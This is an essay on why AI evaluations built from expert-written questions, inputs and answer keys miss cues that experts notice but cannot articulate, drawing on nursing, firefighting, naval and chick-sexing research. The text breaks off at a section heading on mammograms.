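# Evaluating AI judgment on tasks where experts rely on cues they cannot articulate

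## What experts cannot say, and why it matters for testing AI

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. Nurses, radiologists, fire commanders and fraud investigators all rely on it to some degree. This makes it hard to test whether an AI system judges as well as they do, because somebody has to write down the test's questions, supporting material and accepted answers, and the test omits anything the experts left out.

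In an invented case, a nurse on a surgical ward phones the doctor on call at two in the morning about a 71-year-old woman who had a bowel operation two days earlier. The woman's pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level are all normal. When the doctor asks what is wrong, the nurse can only say that the patient does not look right. The doctor has other patients with worse charts, so he or she asks for another set of readings later. By six the woman's blood pressure has collapsed and she is on her way to intensive care.

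Something about the patient other than a number on the chart changed the nurse's judgment. A cue is a feature of a situation that changes someone's judgment of it. An unverbalized cue is one that affects an expert's judgment but the expert does not report when asked.

*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies from general hospital wards and reduced 170 descriptions of what had worried nurses to 37 signs in ten groups. Some groups, such as changes in breathing, are close to what nurses routinely measure. Others are further from those measurements, such as a patient who cannot settle, a patient who feels that something is wrong, or a look in the eyes. The reviewers could only call one group "knowing without a rationale". Seven of the studies reported worry before the vital signs worsened. The evidence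 is retrospective, though, and nurses who know that a patient collapsed may remember their worry better than nurses whose patient stayed well.

The general claim comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (2009; first published in 1966) starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), explains how this is possible. When people attend to a whole, they rely on its parts without attending to them. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how she does it. Anyone can pick a friend out of a crowd, but a verbal description of that friend would fit millions of strangers. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from textbooks, but Polanyi held that this knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

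Polanyi also drew on an experiment in which the psychologist Richard Lazarus and a colleague briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. The right ones were easy to see once someone pointed them out. So "cannot tell" may describe a temporary inability, and it matters a good deal whether the inability is temporary or lasting.

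### Three situations that look alike

The nurse who says only that a patient does not look right may never have had a proper chance to say more. A hurried doctor on the telephone is a poor interviewer, and psychologists have not always done better. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), set four conditions for a fair test of what people are aware of:

- Relevance: the question concerns information that actually bears on the judgment.
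- Immediacy: it comes during the judgment or straight after it.
- Sensitivity: the person has the same prompts in view as when judging.
- Reliability: outside pressures, such as a wish to give a respectable answer, do not distort the reply.

Many well-known demonstrations of unconscious judgment fail one or more of these. Newell and Shanks describe a study of general practitioners who made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues. In studies of this kind, the importance experts say they give each cue often poorly matches the weights a statistical model recovers from their decisions. Ten months later, the researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts of such weights, one of them the doctor's own, and asked the doctor to pick the three most like their own. The doctors' choices included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. Some doctors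 could therefore recognise a policy they had not managed to describe, although recognition was far from perfect.

Experts cannot report other cues even under good questioning. In Polanyi's clearest example, people in a laboratory learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, so they could not have described it to an interviewer. Researchers dispute how often skilled work depends on anything similar. Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision making they reviewed. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues, in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree that nobody has established an intelligent unconscious, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences do not exist. One result in the Newell and Shanks review fits poorly with its conclusion. In almost every case, models built from people's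 actual decisions predicted their further decisions better than models built from their stated weights. Newell and Shanks suspect that this is partly an artefact, since people state their weights once, at the end, while the model draws on every decision.

What an expert cannot say also varies. The nurse may not have been aware of the grey tinge of the skin. He may have seen it without knowing that it predicts collapse, or he may have known that too but not how much it influenced his judgment. An interview may fill one of these gaps but not the others.

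Finally, an expert may be able to say what he noticed but have no place to record it. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, point out that electronic health records do not routinely capture a nurse's own assessment of risk, although nurses' worry is the most common reason for calling a hospital's rapid response team, the clinicians who come to patients in sudden decline. The review by Douw and colleagues shows how much records can leave out. Three grounds for worry appeared in studies that drew on nurses' accounts but in none of the five analyses of logged worry calls. These were patients feeling unwell, nurses seeing that a patient looked wrong, and nurses simply knowing that something was wrong. What is recorded may even mislead. According to the review *What factors influence ward nurses’ recognition of and response to patient deterioration?*, nurses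 use changes in vital signs to "package" a patient's decline for doctors, so the number in the notes may not be what the nurse first noticed.

The sociologist Harry Collins offers an explanation for why people confuse these situations. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he distinguishes relational tacit knowledge from somatic knowledge, which depends on the body, and collective knowledge, which depends on belonging to a social group. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It stays unspoken because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the listener needs to hear. People can put it into words, a bit at a time. Until they do, it "looks and feels just like the other kinds", and Collins admits that he confused them in his earlier work.

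This confusion also appears in AI testing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge" about biological threats. The questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who neither knows people in the field nor has done the laboratory work. But if an answer can appear on a multiple-choice test, somebody can put it into words. A high score is therefore evidence about relational knowledge, and doesn't show whether a system could do what the nurse did.

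### How an AI test loses a cue

Most AI tests consist of a task description, inputs, an answer key (the outcomes or expert labels against which evaluators score a system's answers) and a grading rule. In an example from UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, evaluators instruct the system to act as a computer security expert and reply in a few words. One input is a question about how to store passwords. The stored target is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt", and a second AI model judges whether the reply matches it. UK AISI also allows the target to be guidance for the grader instead of a model answer. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI testers, contrasts multiple-choice tests with open-ended ones, which evaluators typically use when objective grading criteria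 are hard to define.

Suppose a hospital wants to test an AI system that monitors patients for deterioration, and it builds the test from old cases, including that of the 71-year-old woman.

The task description can leave out the cue. When the designers ask hospital staff what the job consists of, the staff describe its official part, which is checking readings against limits. The system is then told to state whether a set of readings calls for a review, and it correctly answers no. But some hospitals let nurses call for help on worry alone. The instruction would leave out every call prompted by worry rather than a reading, and these made up nearly a quarter of calls to the response team at one hospital cited in *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025).

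Cues that experts cannot articulate can be missing from an AI system's inputs. For example, the system may get a patient's chart, which has no entry for how the patient looked. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), an essay on software, states that information an AI tool cannot access cannot affect its results. Anything the expert can perceive that is absent from the data given to the AI system is private information. Richer data reduce the amount of private information, sometimes in ways nobody would predict. Polanyi tells of the spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only on seeing a film of him walking.

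The answer key can also leave out what the nurse noticed. If a panel of doctors labels the old cases by reading the same charts, they will mark the woman as stable, and a system that called her stable will be marked correct. A key based on what happened to the patients is better, because it would mark that answer wrong. But that key fails in the cases where the expert did the most good. If the doctor had come at two o'clock and treated her in time, she would never have gone to intensive care, and the key would list the nurse's call as a false alarm.

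The grading rule comes last. If the system answers in free text, graders need criteria, and they might award points for naming the abnormal reading, citing the limit it crossed and proposing treatment. An answer such as "The readings are normal, but someone should go and look at her" would earn no points under those criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 42 tasks, models trained directly on texts predict people's preferences among them better than written criteria do, but it does not claim that the difference is tacit knowledge.

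None of these losses shows up as an error, because the panel and the system worked from the same chart. Whatever the chart lacked is missing from both the question and the answer key, so the two agree. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, points out that a benchmark yields a number about particular items, such as 430 right out of 500, while the people who quote it care about something wider. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, accepts that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

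### Counting hits and misses

Suppose, again hypothetically, that the hospital tries its system on 1,000 past patients, 40 of whom deteriorated. The system flags 30 of the 40, and also 96 of the 960 who stayed well. The ten it misses all had normal charts. The table shows the effect by scoring these answers first against what happened to the patients, and then against the labels of doctors who saw only the charts and so marked those ten as stable. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.

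| | Key: what happened | Key: doctors reading charts |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 30 | 30 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 0 |
| Non-cases flagged | 96 | 96 |
| Non-cases left unflagged | 864 | 874 |
| Sensitivity | 30/40 = 75% | 30/30 = 100% |
| Specificity | 864/960 = 90.0% | 874/970 = 90.1% |
| AUC | 0.825 | 0.951 |

The system gave the same answers in both columns. Only the key changed, and the ten missed patients turned into ten correct answers.

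AUC, in the bottom row, is the chance that a randomly chosen true case is ranked above a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the left column, pairing each of the 40 patients who deteriorated with each of the 960 who did not gives 38,400 pairs. A pair counts as one point if only the patient who deteriorated was flagged, and half a point if both or neither were flagged. The total is 31,680 points, which divided by 38,400 gives an AUC of 0.825. Most systems give a graded risk instead of a flag, which leaves fewer ties, but the calculation is the same.

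Evaluators can score an expert's judgment without knowing what the expert noticed. Romero-Brufau and colleagues had nurses on four hospital units grade their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever it changed, across 31,159 patient-shifts. The grade predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.964, or 0.920 when the researchers merged the five levels into three. Both figures are high, but the nurses could also read the charts, so the design cannot separate intuition from ordinary analysis. A worried nurse also calls a doctor, who may then order the transfer, so the nurse's worry could have led to some of the transfers it predicted.

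### Skill or prejudice

The nurse has been right so far only because the example was constructed that way. A judgment that nobody can explain may equally be skill or prejudice, and the person who holds it cannot feel the difference. The publisher's description of Polanyi's book counts "prejudgments" as tacit knowledge, along with tradition and inherited practices. Newell and Shanks quote other researchers' worry that experts without insight into their own judgments "may be unconsciously biased", and one of their own examples is a lawyer who rejects a potential juror because of an unconscious stereotype. A similar bias could arise in nursing, because Byrne and colleagues trace worry to knowing the patient, and a nurse may know some patients much less well than others, for instance those with whom he shares no language.

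A test therefore cannot treat the expert's judgment as the right answer, because it would then penalize a system for not sharing the expert's prejudices. Intuition deserves trust under some conditions, such as long practice with prompt feedback, but even then someone has to measure its error rate. In the study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, reviewers confirmed 380 of the 492 deteriorations that nurses suspected, or 77%. The rate was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the rest. Some of the 112 unconfirmed alarms were surely mistakes. But the reviewers had no contact with the patients and judged each case afterwards from a summary and the medical record, so they may also have rejected concerns based on something the record lacked. The figures don't show how many.

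## Interviews and observation of experts at work

When a record omits what a nurse noticed, researchers can ask the nurse. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, which studies how experienced people decide in real working conditions, have interviewed experts since the 1980s. They usually ask about one particular case, go through it several times, and infer from the details what the expert was responding to, rather than asking experts to explain themselves. These interviews have revealed cues that textbooks did not list, which designers of AI tests need, but in at least one case an expert sincerely reported a cue that was not there.

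### Fire commanders and the single option

The tradition grew out of a study of firefighters. The US Army had a decision-making doctrine that its soldiers usually did not follow. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein took an Army contract to find out how people decide when they have only seconds. According to textbooks, a decision maker lists the options, scores each one on several dimensions and picks the highest total. Klein expected that fire commanders would save time by comparing just two options.

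*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience. The researchers divided 32 incidents into 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. In 127 of them (81%), the commander recognised the situation as familiar and took the action suited to it. In 18, the commander compared options. Eight of those came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had met. In the remaining 11, the commander had to invent a course of action.

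The researchers also had a category for choosing among options that somebody else supplied, which is how laboratory studies usually present a decision. None of the 156 decisions fell into it. A multiple-choice test of an AI system also supplies the options, so it leaves out the step of coming up with them, where the commanders relied most on their experience.

These counts need some care because most commanders did not think they had decided anything, so the interviewers had to identify the alternatives themselves, sometimes by asking what a foolish novice might have tried. No formal check showed whether a second coder would have sorted the decision points the same way. However, the interviewers pressed first for signs of deliberate comparison and looked for other explanations only when the commander could not supply any, so their questions were biased against the result they got.

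From these accounts Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model. It runs as follows:

1. The commander takes in the cues, the goals and the likely causes, and matches them to a prototype, a typical kind of fire distilled from many earlier ones.
2. The prototype brings with it expectations about what will happen next, and a queue of actions with the most typical at the front.
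3. The commander imagines carrying out the first action in this particular place.
4. If the action works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it. If it fails, the next action in the queue gets the same treatment.
5. If events violate the expectations, the commander stops and sizes up the situation again.

In one rescue in the study, the commander went through most of these steps in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger everyone. A rescue strap had the same fault, and he could not think of a simple way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders,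 which fastens from behind with one buckle, and he ordered his crew to use it. The belt was made to fit a sturdy firefighter in a heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

Experts who rely on recognition quickly find a workable answer but may never think of the best one. An evaluator who used this commander's choice as the answer key would mark the rope wrong, even though it was the better option.

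The fifth step produced the study's most famous case. A lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire, but the water had little effect. He began to feel uneasy and ordered everyone out. Within a minute, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Under close questioning, as Klein (1998) recounts in *Sources of Power*, he recalled that the living room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire and too quiet for a fire that hot. The floor had muffled the noise. A photograph of the room would not have captured either cue. Klein suggests that the lieutenant found the cues hard to report because he was reacting to things that were not happening.

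### Four passes through one incident

The questioning that revealed this became the critical decision method, a form of cognitive task analysis. In cognitive task analysis, researchers use structured interviews and observation to find the cues and strategies behind skilled work. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes the critical decision method as four "sweeps" through the same event.

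The incident chosen in the first sweep must be one in which the expert's own decisions affected the outcome. In an intensive care study that Brown and her co-authors use as an example, the interviewers asked consultants to recall a difficult referral on which the medical specialties had disagreed. The expert tells the story from start to finish with as little interruption as possible, and the interviewer then checks whether anything relevant happened before or after the events described.

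In the second sweep, the interviewer tells the story back to the expert and invites corrections. They lay the events out on a timeline, often with movable sticky notes, and mark the points where the expert's view of the situation changed or where things could have gone differently.

In the third sweep, the interviewer returns to each of those points with prepared questions about what the expert saw or heard, what was missing, what it meant to them, what they expected to happen next, and what else they considered. A lieutenant who first credited a sixth sense may now remember that the room was quiet.

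In the last sweep, the interviewer asks what the expert would have done if some detail had been different, and how a novice might have handled the same case. The novice question is especially useful for finding unverbalized cues, because experts tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and imagining someone who would miss it can bring it to mind.

These methods take time. The firefighter interviews lasted about two hours each, and coding an incident took another three to seven hours. The methods also depend on which experts the researchers can recruit. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, warn that the most senior people may be too busy, that rank and years of service are poor guides to skill, and that less verbal people may decline to take part even when they are the best qualified. This last problem is serious for the study of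 tacit knowledge because the people who find their knowledge hardest to put into words are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

Observation avoids some of this because it does not rely on the expert to mention things, but the important moments are rare. Klein's team rode along on fire calls but gave up because they decided they saw too few fires to justify keeping observers on call. Observation works better when the work is continuous. *From beginner to expert*, a study of critical care nurses, combined group interviews with close observation and found that nurses at different levels of skill notice and respond to different things. In *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems*, Baxter studied a neonatal unit that was due to receive a computer system for advising on ventilator settings. The analysis covered how the unit worked before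 moving on to critical decision interviews, because staff may reject a system that does not fit local practice, even if its advice is good.

### Nurses who were ahead of the blood test

The study most relevant to AI testing took place in a neonatal intensive care unit. Some of the babies weighed less than two pounds, and an infection could kill them before antibiotics took effect. According to Klein, experienced nurses could look at such a baby and tell the doctor when to start treatment. Sometimes the laboratory test came back negative but the baby went on antibiotics anyway, and the next day's test was usually positive.

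Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, who published the study in 1993, began by asking the nurses how they knew. The nurses said it was intuition or experience and had nothing to add. The researchers then used the method that had worked with firefighters and asked each nurse to recall a specific baby. This time the nurses could remember in detail what had caught their attention. No nurse had seen many infections, and the cues varied from case to case, so Crandall compiled a master list from all the interviews and had specialists in newborn medicine check it.

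Almost half the cues on the list were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Infection tends to make adults more irritable but premature babies less so. Experienced nurses took it as a danger signal when a baby who had cried every time it was lifted onto the scales one day did not cry. The nurses also tended to react to several faint cues together, none of which would have worried them alone.

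The nurses could describe these cues once someone asked about them properly, so much of their knowledge was what Collins calls relational. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that a follow-up with nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings and led to a training programme for new staff.

But specialists' approval and other nurses' agreement show only that the cues are credible. A test designer also needs to know how often a baby with one of these cues turned out to be healthy. The wider literature does not help much, because *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review, found only eight separate nursing studies that had used the method.

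### A missile that seemed to accelerate

Better questions produced better answers in the neonatal study, but the case of HMS Gloucester went differently. In 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the British destroyer was guarding a group of warships about 20 miles off Kuwait. Around five in the morning, a blip appeared on its radar, coming off the coast. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, the officer in charge of air defence, believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile and that he had a minute to live.

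He had no obvious grounds for this. American A-6 aircraft had been flying back over the same stretch of coast at the same speed, and they looked the same on the screen. Many returned with their radar off and were late to switch on the signals that identified them as friendly. Altitude was the one dependable difference. A Silkworm flew at about 1,000 feet and an A-6 at 2,000 to 3,000, but the radar Riley was watching did not measure height. A second radar did, and about 44 seconds into the incident it showed a height of 1,000 feet. Riley gave the order to fire only after that reading, and the ship shot down the Silkworm.

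Riley had come to believe he had extrasensory perception. When Klein's group interviewed him in 1993, he said that he had known within five seconds and that the blip had seemed to be accelerating. The interviewers were satisfied until he left the room and they looked at the recording again. The radar swept about once every four seconds, and seeing acceleration takes at least three sweeps, because the viewer has to compare two distances. The blip had also covered the same distance between sweeps throughout, so it had not accelerated at all.

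Rob Ellis, of Britain's Defence Research Agency, found a way to reconcile the report with the tape. Reflections from the ground hide a low-flying object for longer than a high one. If an A-6 usually showed up on the second sweep after it crossed the coast, the lower-flying Silkworm might not show up until the third. At 600 to 650 knots, one extra sweep puts the first blip roughly 1.3 kilometres further out to sea. To someone who had spent a month watching A-6s, an object that first appeared that far out would seem to have left the coast very fast and then slowed to a normal speed. On this account, Riley perceived acceleration because the missile's low altitude made it first appear further from the coast.

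Riley agreed that this might be the answer, but his agreement is weak evidence, since he had also been sure about the acceleration. A proper check would use old recordings to measure where the A-6s had first appeared. Riley was also certain partly because he was expecting a Silkworm. He had worked out beforehand that the Iraqis were about to lose their launch site and would probably fire soon, and he had warned his crew twice, the second time perhaps five minutes before the missile came.

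Three years earlier, the same kind of readiness had led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an airliner. They became convinced that the approaching aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter and interpreted later information on that assumption. The two crews' convictions may have felt much the same to them. Kahneman and Klein credit the disaster with turning scattered field studies into a movement, because the US Navy responded by funding research on decisions under stress.

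The Gloucester case shows how an expert's explanation can mislead someone designing an AI test. A designer who believed Riley's explanation would create pairs of radar tracks that differed in acceleration. A system that had learned to use the distance from the coast, which was probably the real cue, would fail that test.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein had spent his career studying the successes of intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his on its errors, in a tradition that began with Paul Meehl's finding that simple formulas usually predicted better than clinicians. They expected to disagree, but after working together for several years they agreed on when to trust a professional's hunch.

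They start from a definition by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation calls up something from memory that supplies the answer. For intuition to be reliable, then, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could in principle identify and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

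A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a baby probably gives some sign before it becomes obviously ill. Public information about a company's shares doesn't show their future price, because if it did, the price would already have moved. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust the intuitions of the fire commander and the nurse more than those of the trader. They also describe environments in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century physician correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid because he was spreading the disease himself, by feeling each patient's tongue to confirm his hunch and not washing his hands between patients.

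Confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's figures showed that his unit's assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. According to Kahneman and Klein, nothing in a person's experience distinguishes correct intuitions from faulty ones. Confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, so a small amount of weak but consistent evidence can make someone very confident. An evaluator who chooses which expert judgments to imitate by asking experts how sure they are will choose many wrong ones.

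Skill at one task also does not carry over to the next. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Researchers have found real expertise among nurses, physicians and auditors on some tasks but not on others. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. "As good as an experienced auditor" is therefore a usable standard for an AI system only after someone has named the task and measured how good auditors are at it.

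The valid-cues condition is often hard to check in advance, and Kahneman and Klein sometimes infer whether an environment meets it from how well experts perform there. They conclude that long-range political forecasting is impossible partly because Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than people who read newspapers. They may well be right, but if we judge an environment by its experts' results, we can't then use it as independent evidence about those experts. The feedback condition is easier to check separately. In the neonatal unit, a nurse who missed an infection would soon find out. A nurse who raised a false alarm might not, because the baby would get antibiotics and stay well, and no one would be sure whether the drugs had worked or had never been needed.

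### False alarms and faulty reasons

The interviews have the same gap. Klein admits that in the fire study "we were asking for their best stories", though five of the 32 incidents ended disappointingly. More than half the neonatal nurses wept at some point as they recalled babies who had died, narrow escapes or signs they had overlooked. People are much more likely to remember their successes and disasters than an afternoon when a baby looked a little grey and was fine.

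Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 babies in intensive care develop a dangerous bowel disease. Of those 50, 40 have a swollen belly beforehand, but so do 285 of the 950 who don't develop the disease. An interviewer who starts from remembered cases of the disease will hear about swelling in four out of five, and may well record it as a strong sign. But only 40 of the 325 babies with swelling, or 12%, develop the disease, and the interviewer would never hear about most of the other 285.

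In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied how 19 nurses recognised necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that affects between 1% and 7.7% of babies in neonatal intensive care. Any baby there is likely to show each of its early signs at some point. To counter the bias toward successful hunches, Militello sensibly asked each nurse for a correct suspicion, then a hunch that had proved wrong, and then a case that the nurse had missed or mistaken for something else. On a sample of the material, two coders agreed well about the cues (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only moderately about what the nurses did in response (0.50).

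This is better than collecting successes, but it does not solve the problem. Nurses can report a wrong hunch only if it was strong enough to remember, and most of the 285 healthy babies would never have prompted one. Militello also sorted the cues by how worried the nurse was, not by whether the baby turned out to be ill, so her table shows what alarms nurses rather than what predicts disease.

Militello found few differences between the expert nurses, who averaged ten years in neonatal care, and the less experienced ones, who averaged two. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn the task, but the interviews may also have picked up only what both groups could say. The less experienced group had five nurses, too few to tell which explanation is right.

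The other standing objection is that people often misreport why they did something and give a plausible theory instead of a memory, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly tended to prefer the rightmost pair. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. Newell and Shanks's condition of relevance weakens this evidence a little. If the shoppers looked from left to right and compared each pair with the one before, position affected them only through those comparisons, so asking about position was the wrong question. Still, the reasons the shoppers gave, such as better quality, could not have been right, because the stockings were all the same.

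Naturalistic researchers accept much of this. Kahneman and Klein cite Nisbett and Wilson and agree that nobody should expect decision makers to explain their decisions accurately. They reply that the critical decision method does not depend on explanations. A nurse reports what she observed, such as that the baby did not cry on the scales, and the researcher infers that the silence influenced her. The timeline also helps by putting the expert back into the situation before the questions start.

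This reply is sound, but the Gloucester interview shows its limit. Riley was asked what he had noticed, not why he acted, and he still named something that had not happened. The inquiry got past his mistake because there was a tape to check. The delay before interviews is another problem. Newell and Shanks recommend questioning people immediately, but only about a third of the fire incidents were less than three months old at the interview, and four were more than five years old. From the start, Klein and colleagues made only the modest claim that introspection is "a potentially rich source of hypotheses". A cue from an interview is best treated as a hypothesis to be tested against recordings and outcomes before anyone uses it to grade an AI system.

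### From a cue list to test cases

In their 1989 account of the critical decision method, its inventors Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor list among its uses evaluating the performance of expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the day. Interviews of this kind have already been used to build training cases. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method to derive nursing student training requirements*, combined them with rounds of expert consensus to develop simulations that teach nurses to recognise sepsis. A test for an AI system needs the same kind of material from experts, but with stricter controls.

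Taking the neonatal study as an example, the designer first records what the nurse observed for each cue, what it suggests and what that depends on. For the weighing cue, the baby does not cry when lifted, which suggests infection if the baby has cried before. The designer should also record that the sign suggests the opposite in adults, because a system trained mostly on adult patients may have learned the adult rule.

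The designer then writes cases that differ in one respect at a time. The ones below are hypothetical.

| Case | Earlier weighings | Today | Other information | Expected level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cried every time | Cries | None | Baseline |
| B | Cried every time | Silent | None | Higher than A |
| C | Silent every time | Silent | None | Lower than B |
| D | Cried every time | Silent | Sedative an hour ago | Lower than B |
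| E | Cried every time | Silent | Colour change, more pauses in breathing | Higher than B |

A and B differ only in the cue. A system that has carried over the adult rule will rank A above B. Today's observation is the same in B and C, so only a system that uses the baby's history can tell them apart. D reflects a habit of Militello's experienced nurses, who responded to an odd sign by searching the chart for a harmless explanation. E tests whether the system rates a case as more worrying as faint signs accumulate.

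Each expected answer compares two babies' risk of infection, because the interviews give no basis for putting baby B's risk at, say, 30%. The designer can score the pairs as in AUC, with half credit for a tie, so a system that ignores the cue and gives A and B the same risk does no better on that pair than guessing.

Running the same cases with different inputs helps distinguish missing information from poor judgment. If the system sees only a chart with no entry for crying, A, B and C are identical to it, and it cannot tell them apart however good its judgment is. If it gets the order right once a nurse's note about the crying is added, it lacked only the information. If it still gets the order wrong with the note, its judgment is at fault.

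Ten cues, each present or absent, already allow 1,024 combinations. A manageable set would have 56 cases: one baseline, ten with a single cue and 45 with two cues. This would cover the nurses' point about faint signs in combination, at least for pairs. A specialist should remove the combinations that make no medical sense.

Before any of this can serve as an answer key, someone has to check the expected order against what happened to real babies, including the many who had a cue and stayed well. The check may show that a cue the nurses trust predicts nothing, or that a cue matters only at a certain stage. Militello's nurses mentioned a swelling belly in 45% of their assessments at the second of four levels of concern, but in only 19% at the highest, when other signs had become more prominent. A scoring sheet that gave a point for mentioning the belly in every case would not reflect this difference.

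Some entries are too vague to turn into paired test cases. Militello's list of signs of infection includes "look of the baby". This is a real finding, because nurses kept mentioning it, but it is no more specific than the ward nurse's remark to the doctor that a patient did not look right. The designer cannot write two cases that differ only in the look of the baby without knowing which feature to change. The designer can, however, film babies before anyone knows which of them will fall ill, and have nurses and the AI system rank the same films by risk. Comparing the rankings with which babies later fell ill would show whether something in a baby's look predicts infection and whether the system can detect it too, even if the nurses cannot describe it.

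## Laboratory experiments on what experts perceive and can report

Filming babies could show whether nurses respond to a real cue in a baby's appearance, but it could not identify the cue. In a laboratory, researchers control what an expert sees, so they can search for the cue without relying on the expert's description.

Sexing day-old chicks is the standard example of a skill nobody can explain. Egg producers want to remove the males before paying to feed them, but obvious differences such as the comb take a month to appear. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) describes expert sexers who look at a chick's rear end and simply see that it is male or female, and who often claim to have no idea how. In a passage reprinted in Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, one sexer remembered a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

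### A lesson that took one minute

The psychologist Irving Biederman had puzzled over published pictures of chick genitals, on and off, for almost two decades without finding the difference between males and females. Then he read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) report that when they watched Carlson work, he looked at each chick for about half a second. They asked him to circle the part that mattered in the pictures, and he circled the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the bead bulges outward in males and is flat or concave in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed.

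They put this on a single sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. The sheet explained how to find the bead and said that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. The test had 18 pictures, half male, and the subjects were students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Those who read the sheet improved from 60.5% correct to 84%, while those who took the test twice without it went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same pictures.

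The test understates the advantage of 24 years of practice over a minute's reading, partly because its pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rose to 84%, against 90% for the instructed novices. At work, the professionals reported reaching more than 99%, and hatcheries kept careful records because they paid for each correctly sexed bird. The researchers suspect that the use of photographs explains much of the remaining gap between the test and work. A sexer who is unsure of a live chick can squeeze the bead and watch its shape change. One photograph made a concave bead look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. An AI system could beat experts on a test like this and still be much worse than they are with live birds.

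The pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. Before the lesson, how hard novices found each picture correlated only weakly with how hard professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, which suggests that the professionals were also relying on the shape of the bead. Evaluators can compare experts with an AI system in the same way, since two judges with equal accuracy may be right about different cases. However, a precise comparison needs more than 18 pictures and five experts, and a misleading photograph will raise the correlation because everyone gets it wrong.

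This contradicts much of the legend. The professionals said that they looked for the bead, and some called males "round" and females "pointy". None remembered seeing a simple diagram during training, because they had learned by sorting live birds and having an expert check the results. So a large part of the skill was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which could have been drawn but had not been. The sheet did not teach how to handle the bird or how to recognize the very rare types, in which the shape of the bead is not apparent. Sexers took between two and six years to reach their best, and spent much of that time learning these types. The colleague who saw nothing but knew the chick was a cockerel may have been looking at one of them.

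### Half a second with a mammogram

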